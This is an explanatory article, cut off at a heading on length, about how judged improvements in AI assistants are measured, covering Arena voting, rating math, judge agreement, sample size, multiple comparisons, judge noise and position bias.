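# Evaluating assistant gains in creative writing, safety and reasoning: what counts as a meaningful improvement in judged quality

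## What does it mean to say that one assistant's answers are judged better?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Developers release new versions every few months, and much of the evidence that a new version is better comes from judges, either people or other AI models, that read its answers beside those of an older or rival model and preferred them. Judged quality therefore depends on the judge as well as the answers, and also on who chose the questions and how the verdicts were added up.

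The best-known place for such comparisons is Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under a research organisation called LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt on any subject. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reproduces one user's request for a scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around a wisecracking adventurer. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models if the choice is hard, then votes for Model A, Model B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

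The names stay hidden because a voter who knows that one scene comes from a famous model may favour it for that reason. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter gave it before seeing the names. Because an answer can still reveal which model wrote it, a keyword filter described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) removes conversations that mention a model or its maker.

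A single vote is very weak evidence that one model is better, because the voter may have been in a hurry or may just like something that one answer happens to mention. Other people therefore compare the same two models on other prompts, and developers report the combined result. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Other groups have copied the format. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to complete data analyses, and lists Copilot Arena, which covers code completions inside a programmer's editor, and SciArena, which covers questions about the scientific literature.

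A comparison can also use a fixed list of prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, that every model answers. Anyone can repeat such a test, but the questions may leak into later models' training data. Arena instead collects new prompts from its users each time, so the questions depend on who those users are, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

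### Judges and formats

Public voters are plentiful and bring their own questions, but few of them check facts. To measure how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students act as experts and rejudge a random sample of Arena battles, blind, with a search engine available and three to five minutes for each. The public had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much smaller Llama-2-13b in 81.2% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the public preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 76.3% of battles and the experts in 82.5% and 89.4%. Changing the judge therefore moved the result by as much as 13 points, although the answers were the same. The public agreed with an expert less often than the experts agreed with each other, by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes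 or overlooked factual errors. Even with fact-checking, the two experts differed by seven points on the second pairing.

An LLM judge is a large language model that a tester prompts or trains to judge answers in place of a voter. It reads the question and the answers and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Answer keys and proof checkers are two other kinds of judge, and they don't rely on taste. An answer key holds the correct result, which a program compares with the assistant's result. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Both are very reliable for the one thing they test, but they can't judge anything else.

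A judge either says which of two answers to the same prompt is better (pairwise comparison) or gives a single answer a mark, say from 1 to 10 (pointwise scoring). Either format can include a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference answer (a known correct solution). Reference answers can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only 3 when it first solved the question itself and was then shown its own solution as a reference.

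Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so Arena's 427 models would form 90,951 pairs. Pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer, but it may miss small differences that are clear when two answers are compared side by side, and its scores are likely to shift more if the tester changes the judge.

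Human standards shift too. Arena voters compare two answers, but they can also choose "both are bad", a pointwise judgment that neither answer was good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked both kinds of judgment in 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of fixed model versions, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change.

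The models had not changed, so either the voters had become harder to please or their questions had become harder to answer. The rise appeared within individual voters and remained after controlling for language and difficulty. Those controls relied on labels, because the log contained no prompt text, but rising standards still look like the better explanation. The same data also give reason to doubt that a win means the voter was satisfied. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet across the whole site voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

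### Win rates and ties

The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent, usually counting a tie as half a win. When the opponent is the same in every test, it is called the baseline model.

Suppose a developer compares a new assistant with its predecessor on 200 prompts. The new one wins 96, loses 80 and ties 24. With ties as halves the win rate is (96 + 12) / 200, which is 54%. With ties left out it is 96 / 176, or 54.5%. The choice hardly matters here, because ties are few and the contest is close. (Sampling error matters a good deal more: 200 prompts are too few to tell 54% from an even split.)

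How ties are counted can change a win rate a lot. If a new model has 30 wins, 10 losses and 160 ties against the old one, its win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win and 75% when ties are excluded. Both figures are correct, but the 75% covers only the 40 comparisons in which judges saw a difference. A claim that "users preferred the new model 75% of the time" could therefore describe an upgrade that most judges noticed or one that most did not, so the number of ties has to be reported with it.

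A win rate also has to be reported with its baseline, because 54% against last month's strongest model is a much greater achievement than 54% against a weak model from 2023.

### From votes to ratings

Arena puts all its models on one scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every contestant a single number, its strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths a and b:

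P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two assistants have equal strengths, each has a one-half chance of winning. A program estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. The site draws some pairings more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. Otherwise, the pairings drawn most often would dominate the result.

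The published ratings are these strengths on a scale like that of chess. Arena multiplies by 400 and adds 1000, which changes no prediction. The strengths here are in powers of ten instead of powers of e, and the conversion from a rating gap to an expected win rate is:

expected win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

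| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 28 | 54.0% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The 54% in the worked example thus corresponds to a lead of about 28 points. On 22 November 2026, the top two models in Arena's text ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had scores of 1,527 and 1,520. A seven-point lead corresponds to 51 of every 100 votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each model. This is a very small gap between first and second place, even before accounting for sampling error.

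Ratings can predict the result for two models that have not been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the rating method multiplies the odds to 2.25 to 1, which gives A a 69% chance of beating C. This is useful, but it relies on the strong assumption that a single number can sum up an assistant. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over Llama-2-70b-chat varied widely by topic. They sampled 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the two models' answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poetry and 53.3% on recommending films. An overall rating averages such figures over whatever mixture of questions the voters sent, so a developer could raise it by improving only on the most common kind.

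Arena's procedure has changed several times. It began with Elo ratings, the chess system, which update after each game and so give recent games more weight. That suits a player who is improving. In December 2023 LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, in which the order of the votes makes no difference, which suits a released model because it mostly stays the same. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Leaving ties out stretches the scale. In Arena's rankings, it raises the top model's rating from 1526 to 1550 and its lead over the fourth model from 19 points to 24.

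Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since 12 May those votes have counted towards the ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these battles have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. It also notes that the statistical model now corrects for which answer appears on the left and for whether a model shares a developer with the one that answered earlier in the chat. Ratings from April and November 2026 are therefore based on somewhat different tasks. Arena is also now a company that earns its money by selling evaluations to developers, including some whose models it ranks.

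### Agreement between judges

One way to test a judge is to measure its agreement with another judge, meaning the share of items on which both give the same verdict. In the Berkeley comparison, public voters agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of battles, and the two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%.

Agreement of 80% sounds high until one remembers that two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

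kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of items, and each prefers A half the time. By chance, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each judge instead prefers A on 70% of items, chance agreement rises to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. With a 90/10 split, chance agreement is 0.82, so 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

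LLM judges nevertheless became common because of their raw agreement with people. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave the MT-Bench questions to six models, ranging from the base LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of public votes from Chatbot Arena, again without ties. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and GPT-4 seemed to match a person's verdicts about as well as another person would.

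That result is dated, since it concerns one judge from 2023 and the answers of models from that period. It was also weaker than it sounded, because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, but a judge who always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The choice of models also raised the agreement rate. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, and their six models were mostly far apart. A developer who compares a new version with the last one is usually comparing models of similar quality, where agreement is lower.

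Later tests of LLM judges have used stricter criteria. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators, whose average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.801 with one another. The scores of 36 judges correlated strongly with the human scores, but only 27 judges reached the study's top tier once it also applied kappa. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always scores one point higher than people do can correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

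When the correct labels are known, a judge can be checked against them instead of against another judge. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a judge marks positive, and specificity is the share of actual negatives that it marks negative. Suppose 10 of 100 answers break a safety rule. One judge catches 8 of the 10 and clears 81 of the other 90, so its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90%, and it is right about 89 answers. A second judge that declares every answer safe without reading it is right about 90, so it has the higher accuracy even though its sensitivity is zero.

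### What there is to check

How well anyone can check an answer against the truth depends on the task. Many reasoning questions have a correct answer. For example, one MT-Bench question is to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the answer is 0 whatever the judge thinks of the explanation. Voters' preferences are a poor replacement for an answer key on such questions, but many other reasoning tasks, such as weighing a medical decision or a business plan, have no answer key.

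Judging safety means checking whether an answer follows a policy, a set of rules about what the assistant should refuse, allow or handle with care. A judge can apply these rules much as a moderator would, but people can dispute both the rules and how they apply to borderline requests. Preference votes are a bad guide to safety because a user who asks for something forbidden may well prefer the assistant that supplies it. The two papers behind Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, by their own account, measured helpfulness and largely left safety aside.

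Creative writing has the fewest objective criteria for judging an answer. Another MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence, but whether the post is engaging depends on how readers respond, which may vary.

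## How large must a difference be before it is more than noise?

A developer who tests a new assistant on a few hundred prompts wants to know how it would do on all the prompts that users might send. A different few hundred would have given a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures how far a win rate typically strays from its true value because of this luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation for AI tests by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons without ties, it is:

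standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a new assistant wins 54% of comparisons with the old one on 500 prompts. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 49.6% to 58.4%. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true win rate. This interval contains 50%, so the new assistant may be no better than the old one, though it may also be a good deal better.

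When a tie counts as half a win, each verdict scores 0, ½ or 1, and the standard error is √(variance of the scores / n). A tie scores close to the average, so ties reduce the variance. A test with 96 wins, 80 losses and 24 ties gives a win rate of 54%, with an interval from 47.5% to 60.5%. A test with 30 wins, 10 losses and 160 ties gives 55%, with an interval from 52.0% to 58.0%. The win rates are nearly equal, but only the second is good evidence of an improvement, because its 40 decisive verdicts split three to one.

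### How many comparisons a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Developers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a win rate near one half, the number of independent comparisons they need is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here d is the true win rate minus 0.5. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when both sides are equally likely to win.

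| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With one verdict on each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, an evaluator could reliably detect only a win rate of at least about 66%, which is far higher than most new versions achieve against the previous one. Miller gives a similar formula for the difference between two models' test scores. Under plausible assumptions about how much the scores vary, detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

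When a test is too small, its significant results also exaggerate the difference. Suppose the true win rate is 52% and the developer uses 200 prompts. The result will differ significantly from 50% only about 9% of the time. For a significant result in the new assistant's favour, the measured win rate must reach 57%, which is seven points above 50% when the true rate is only two points above. If a developer runs many small tests and announces only the significant gains, most of those gains will shrink when the tests are repeated.

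### Repeated verdicts on one prompt

All these figures assume that the comparisons are independent. Five people who vote on the same pair of answers tend to agree because they are reacting to the same prompt and texts, so the fifth vote adds much less information than a vote on a new prompt would. Repeated comparisons also add less information when an assistant answers one prompt five times, or when one person votes on many prompts.

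Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. If each cluster has m verdicts, and verdicts in the same cluster have correlation r, then n verdicts are worth roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Suppose the 500 verdicts in the first example came from 100 prompts with five votes each, and r is 0.5. They are then worth about 167 independent verdicts, and the interval around 54% widens to 46–62%.

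Allowing for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. The 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same school maths problems in several languages, allowing for the repeated problems nearly doubled the standard error.

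Repeats still have a use, because an assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The variance of an average score has two parts, one from which questions the developer happened to choose and one from the randomness of each answer:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

K is the number of answers per question. Raising K shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, scores are right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, which is the reduction from tripling the number of questions.

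Testers might instead remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it varies its wording. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can even add noise. In one of his examples, the model now always gets a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always gets it wrong if it had a 40% chance, and the spread between questions triples.

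### Why both models need the same prompts

Some prompts are harder than others, so if each model gets its own set, one may score higher because its set was easier. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error, but only if the analysis compares the models' scores prompt by prompt.

Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 exam questions, and the new one gets 720 right against the old one's 700. If the developer treats the scores as separate samples, the interval for the two-point difference runs from −2 to +6. But suppose the assistants were both right or both wrong on 940 questions, the new one alone was right on 40, and the old one alone on 20. Because their results differed on only 60 questions, a paired analysis gives a narrower interval, from +0.5 to +3.5. It can therefore establish a gain that could not be established from two separate error bars, without adding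 questions to the test.

A head-to-head comparison is already paired because the judge sees two answers to the same prompt. Pairing the results by prompt matters when each assistant is scored separately, including when each score is a win rate against the same third model.

Miller's paper compares two invented models to show how much the analysis can change a conclusion. Dreadnought leads Galleon by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on a maths test. The data support only Galleon's lead. The maths test has 5,000 problems, and the interval for that lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8. The intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, because the coding test has only 164 problems and the MGSM questions come in clusters.

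### Picking the best of many

During training a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may test each one against the current assistant. If 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the current assistant, and each has its own independent test, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. With 500 prompts per test, the best of the 20 will score about 54% on average through luck alone. The 54% in the first example is thus weaker evidence still if it belongs to the winner of such a contest. (Tests that share prompts are not fully independent, which reduces the effect somewhat.)

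Splitting results into categories creates the same problem. If 500 prompts are divided evenly among ten subjects, an assistant that has not improved will still score about 61% on average in its best subject. A release note that reports only that subject, say "users prefer its poetry 61% of the time", is accurate but gives no evidence of progress. Checking results as they come in and stopping once they are significant also produces false alarms. Five evenly spaced checks raise the risk from 5% to about 14%.

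One remedy is to divide the accepted risk by the number of tests, called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 checkpoints, each test must meet a 0.25% threshold. On 500 prompts, a checkpoint then needs a win rate of nearly 57% instead of 54.4%, and detecting a true 55% takes about 1,490 comparisons instead of 784. It is often simpler to pick the winner on one set of prompts and test it once on a fresh set, where the luck that helped it win won't carry over.

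### Reading Arena's margins

Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating. For the week ending 6 September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ±5 from 27,189 votes and its Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ±4 from 72,099 votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, so the models are nearly tied and the gap could be anything from about −4 to +8. Even an exact two-point lead would matter little, since it predicts a win rate of only 50.3%. Detecting a lead that small with 80% power would take about 237,000 direct votes between the two models.

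First and tenth place in the table were 15 points apart, so the leader would have beaten the tenth model in about 52 of 100 votes. A 30-point lead predicts a win rate of only about 54%.

By late November the leaders had changed, but the top ten were still close together, spanning 26 points. IT之家's table for the week ending 22 November gives margins of ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon and ±5 for Gemini 4 Argon, so the seven-point gap between them has a margin of about 11 points. Confirming a gap of that size would take roughly 19,000 votes between the two leaders alone, and Carbon had 4,262 votes against all its opponents. A week later, IT之家 reported the same scores for both leaders and highlighted the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro for climbing from 29th place to 27th. Its rating had risen from 1482 to 1483, while its margin of error the week before was eight points.

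Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of calling any overlap a tie is slightly too strict. With margins of ±5 and ±4, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches nine points, but a gap of seven is already significant.

### A judge that changes its verdict

An LLM judge adds noise beyond the sampling error that comes from the prompts, because it may give a different verdict when it reads the same two answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of a pair's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%.

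Flip rates varied widely around the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about a third of the questions produced no flips. But 28% of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. At a rate of 20%, two runs disagree about a third of the time. One reasoning question had a rate of 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie, and on this question its most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials.

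These numbers come from a hard case. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. He also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips come from the judges' preference for a position rather than from randomness. Judges would surely be steadier on answers that differed more, but developers usually have to compare close pairs. Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them, and rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

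Random flips in a judge's verdicts pull the measured win rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge's majority verdict over many repeats favours the new assistant on 55% of prompts, but any single run contradicts that verdict 13.6% of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.55 × 0.864 + 0.45 × 0.136, or 53.6%. Detecting this smaller lead takes almost 1,500 comparisons, compared with 784 for a 55% win rate.

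Repeating each comparison and taking the majority is a natural response. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 trials on average for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, and 15 on the least stable questions. This is worth doing if the verdict on a particular answer matters. For an overall win rate it is usually wasteful, since 784 prompts judged 11 times each need 8,624 verdicts, while 1,500 prompts judged once do the same job. (New prompts do cost something too, because both assistants have to answer them.)

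When answers need to be judged repeatedly, some need more repeats than others. For judges that give scores, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, proposed scoring every answer a few times to see how much its scores vary, then using each further query on the answer whose average score is least certain. An answer whose scores have four times the variance of another's gets about four times as many queries. On a public set of rated answers, the method needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error.

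Repeating a judgement removes only the random part of a judge's error, not a consistent bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, over about 541,000 judgements. Two judges already in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect repeatability, but still showed a severe bias towards answers in one position.

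### Ranking models that are close

Developers often justify an LLM judge by showing that its ranking of models matches Arena's. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that this check, like the early tests of GPT-4 as a judge, mostly involves models that differ greatly in ability. They measured how well the rankings from eight automatic tests matched Arena's, first over all pairs of models and then only over pairs with similar scores on the given test.

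They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. The most widely used of the tests was AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The version that corrects for answer length had a tau of 0.87 with Arena over all pairs, but only 0.20 for models less than two points apart, the size of gain that researchers typically report. This means that AlpacaEval and Arena agreed on the order of about 93% of all pairs and about 60% of close pairs, where chance would give 50%.

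| Test | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Close means less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 | 2 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 2 points |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 | 2 points |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.5 points |

MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, so typical gains on it are smaller. The Arena data are from May 2024, so the exact figures come from older models and judges.

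Bad judging is only part of the explanation. A win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a two-point difference between models is often within AlpacaEval's sampling error. Arena's ratings have errors too, and when two models are almost equal, even a perfect judge would often disagree with a noisy human ranking. Whatever the cause, a developer who sees a two-point gain on such a test faces the same uncertainty, and the high overall correlation gives no reason to trust the gain. According to *The Progress Illusion*, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences reported only AlpacaEval results.

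### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The choice of baseline can change a ranking even if nothing is noisy. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three assistants rank as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These verdicts are non-transitive, as in rock, paper, scissors. If C is the baseline, B ranks above A because B beats C and A loses to C, even though A beats B directly. No formula that gives each model a single strength rating, including Arena's, can represent this pattern.

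Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different ability and on 8.5% for three similar models. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts however far apart the models were in ability. Much of this came from position bias, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where the order of the answers did not affect its preferences.

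The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the prompts. Among 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The win rates were still not fully consistent with each other. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Inconsistencies of this size are enough to reorder a ranking of models with similar scores. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, any two of the rankings gave 61% of the models the same rank. Rank is a sensitive measure, since a tiny change can swap two nearly equal models, but it is also what developers advertise.

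A poorly matched baseline can also hide differences between models. If it is much stronger than two other models, it beats both on nearly every prompt, so both win rates are close to zero however much the two models differ. *The Progress Illusion* tested this with human votes, using a release of 55,000 Arena votes. It ranked models by their results against a single opponent and compared that ranking with Arena's official one. Across ten opponents, tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and it was lowest for the GPT-4 model that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. Sampling error must explain part of the disagreement, because each opponent had only about 4,900 votes spread across more than 60 models, an average of fewer than 80 per model.

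Comparing every model with every other and fitting ratings to all the results makes the ranking depend less on any one opponent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that this raised the tau between the length-controlled ranking and Arena's from 0.82 to 0.86. Because it takes many more comparisons, they also tested a tournament that needs fewer, placing each new model by matching it against opponents of similar strength. The results were almost identical. A developer who only wants to know whether the new assistant is better than the old one can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly.

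### Real but too small to notice

With enough comparisons, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A win rate of 51% over 100,000 independent comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of 50.7% to 51.3%, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But judges preferred the old assistant's answer in 49% of comparisons, and a user who switched to the new one would be unlikely to notice the difference.

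Arena's most popular models have enough votes that even very small differences between them can be statistically significant. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes and a margin of error of ±3 points. Between two models with margins that small, a gap of about five points is significant, yet the higher-rated model is expected to win less than 51% of the time.

A developer can guard against overstating such results by deciding before the test what size of gain would be worth having, and then comparing the whole interval with that threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 55% win rate:

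| Result | 95% interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 54% of 500 | 49.6% to 58.4% | Too uncertain to tell |
| 60% of 500 | 55.7% to 64.3% | A real gain, large enough to matter |
| 51% of 100,000 | 50.7% to 51.3% | A real gain, too small to matter |
| 50% of 5,000 | 48.6% to 51.4% | No sign of a gain, and a worthwhile one is very unlikely |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse because neither result is significant. A worthwhile gain is still possible after the test on 500 prompts, but the test on 5,000 practically rules one out.

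The right threshold depends on the task, because a win rate measures how often one answer is better but not by how much. If an assistant stopped giving dangerous medical advice on one prompt in 200 and was otherwise unchanged, its win rate against the old version would rise from 50% to 50.25%. Detecting that rise from preference votes would take more than 300,000 comparisons, although the change might matter more than a livelier style that wins 60% of the time.

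## What do judges reward besides quality?

A larger test narrows the confidence interval around a win rate, but it does not correct for a judge that consistently favours something other than quality. Researchers look for such biases by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Position

An LLM judge reads the question and both answers as one long text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models make the best use of material near the beginning and end of a long text. The order of the answers can therefore affect which one the judge prefers.

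Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge always picks the first answer on 30% of pairs and splits the rest evenly. A model wins 30% + 35% = 65% of pairs if it always appears first and 35% if it always appears second. Averaging over both orders gives the correct 50%. Testers can get this average by judging every pair in both orders or, with half as many judgments, by choosing the order at random for each pair.

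Averaging the results from both presentation orders does not recover the verdicts that position decided. If position decides 30% of verdicts and the judge prefers the new, better assistant in 60% of the rest, that assistant wins 72% of comparisons when it appears first and 42% when it appears second, an average of 57%. Its margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to seven, and detecting it takes about 400 comparisons instead of 196.

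Zarei and colleagues measured position bias. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four LLM judges then read each article and picked the better of two summaries of nearly equal length, once in each order. On 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, the judge picked the same position both times, so its choice of summary changed when the order did.

The direction of the position bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position both times on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came after them, it picked the first both times on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge's position bias measured with one prompt will be the same with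 another.

Noise can explain some reversals, but only up to a limit. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability p each time, whatever the order. It reverses when the order is swapped with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this test to four families of older open models. The judge from Google's Gemma 2 family reversed on 78.8% of pairs, far too many for noise alone. A judge that ignored the answers and picked the first position 88% of the time would reverse about that often. A rate below 50% doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias, since it could come from noise, a mild position bias or both.

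Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders in 795 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of those it picked the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position in both orders in only 106 comparisons. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight judges on answers containing advertisements, found that swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average and 24% of the time for the most consistent judge.

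Adding only a tie option made Zarei and colleagues' judges less consistent in six of the eight settings, although ties should help if position matters most when a judge can't tell two answers apart. This was partly because the judges would declare a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Having judges compare the summaries on separate criteria, write an analysis before each verdict and declare ties where needed cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with separate criteria alone. But the judges then declared a tie in both orders more than half the time, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Nobody collected human verdicts, so it is unclear how many of those ties were right.

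Scoring one answer at a time doesn't remove every order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores or criteria influences the result.

### Length

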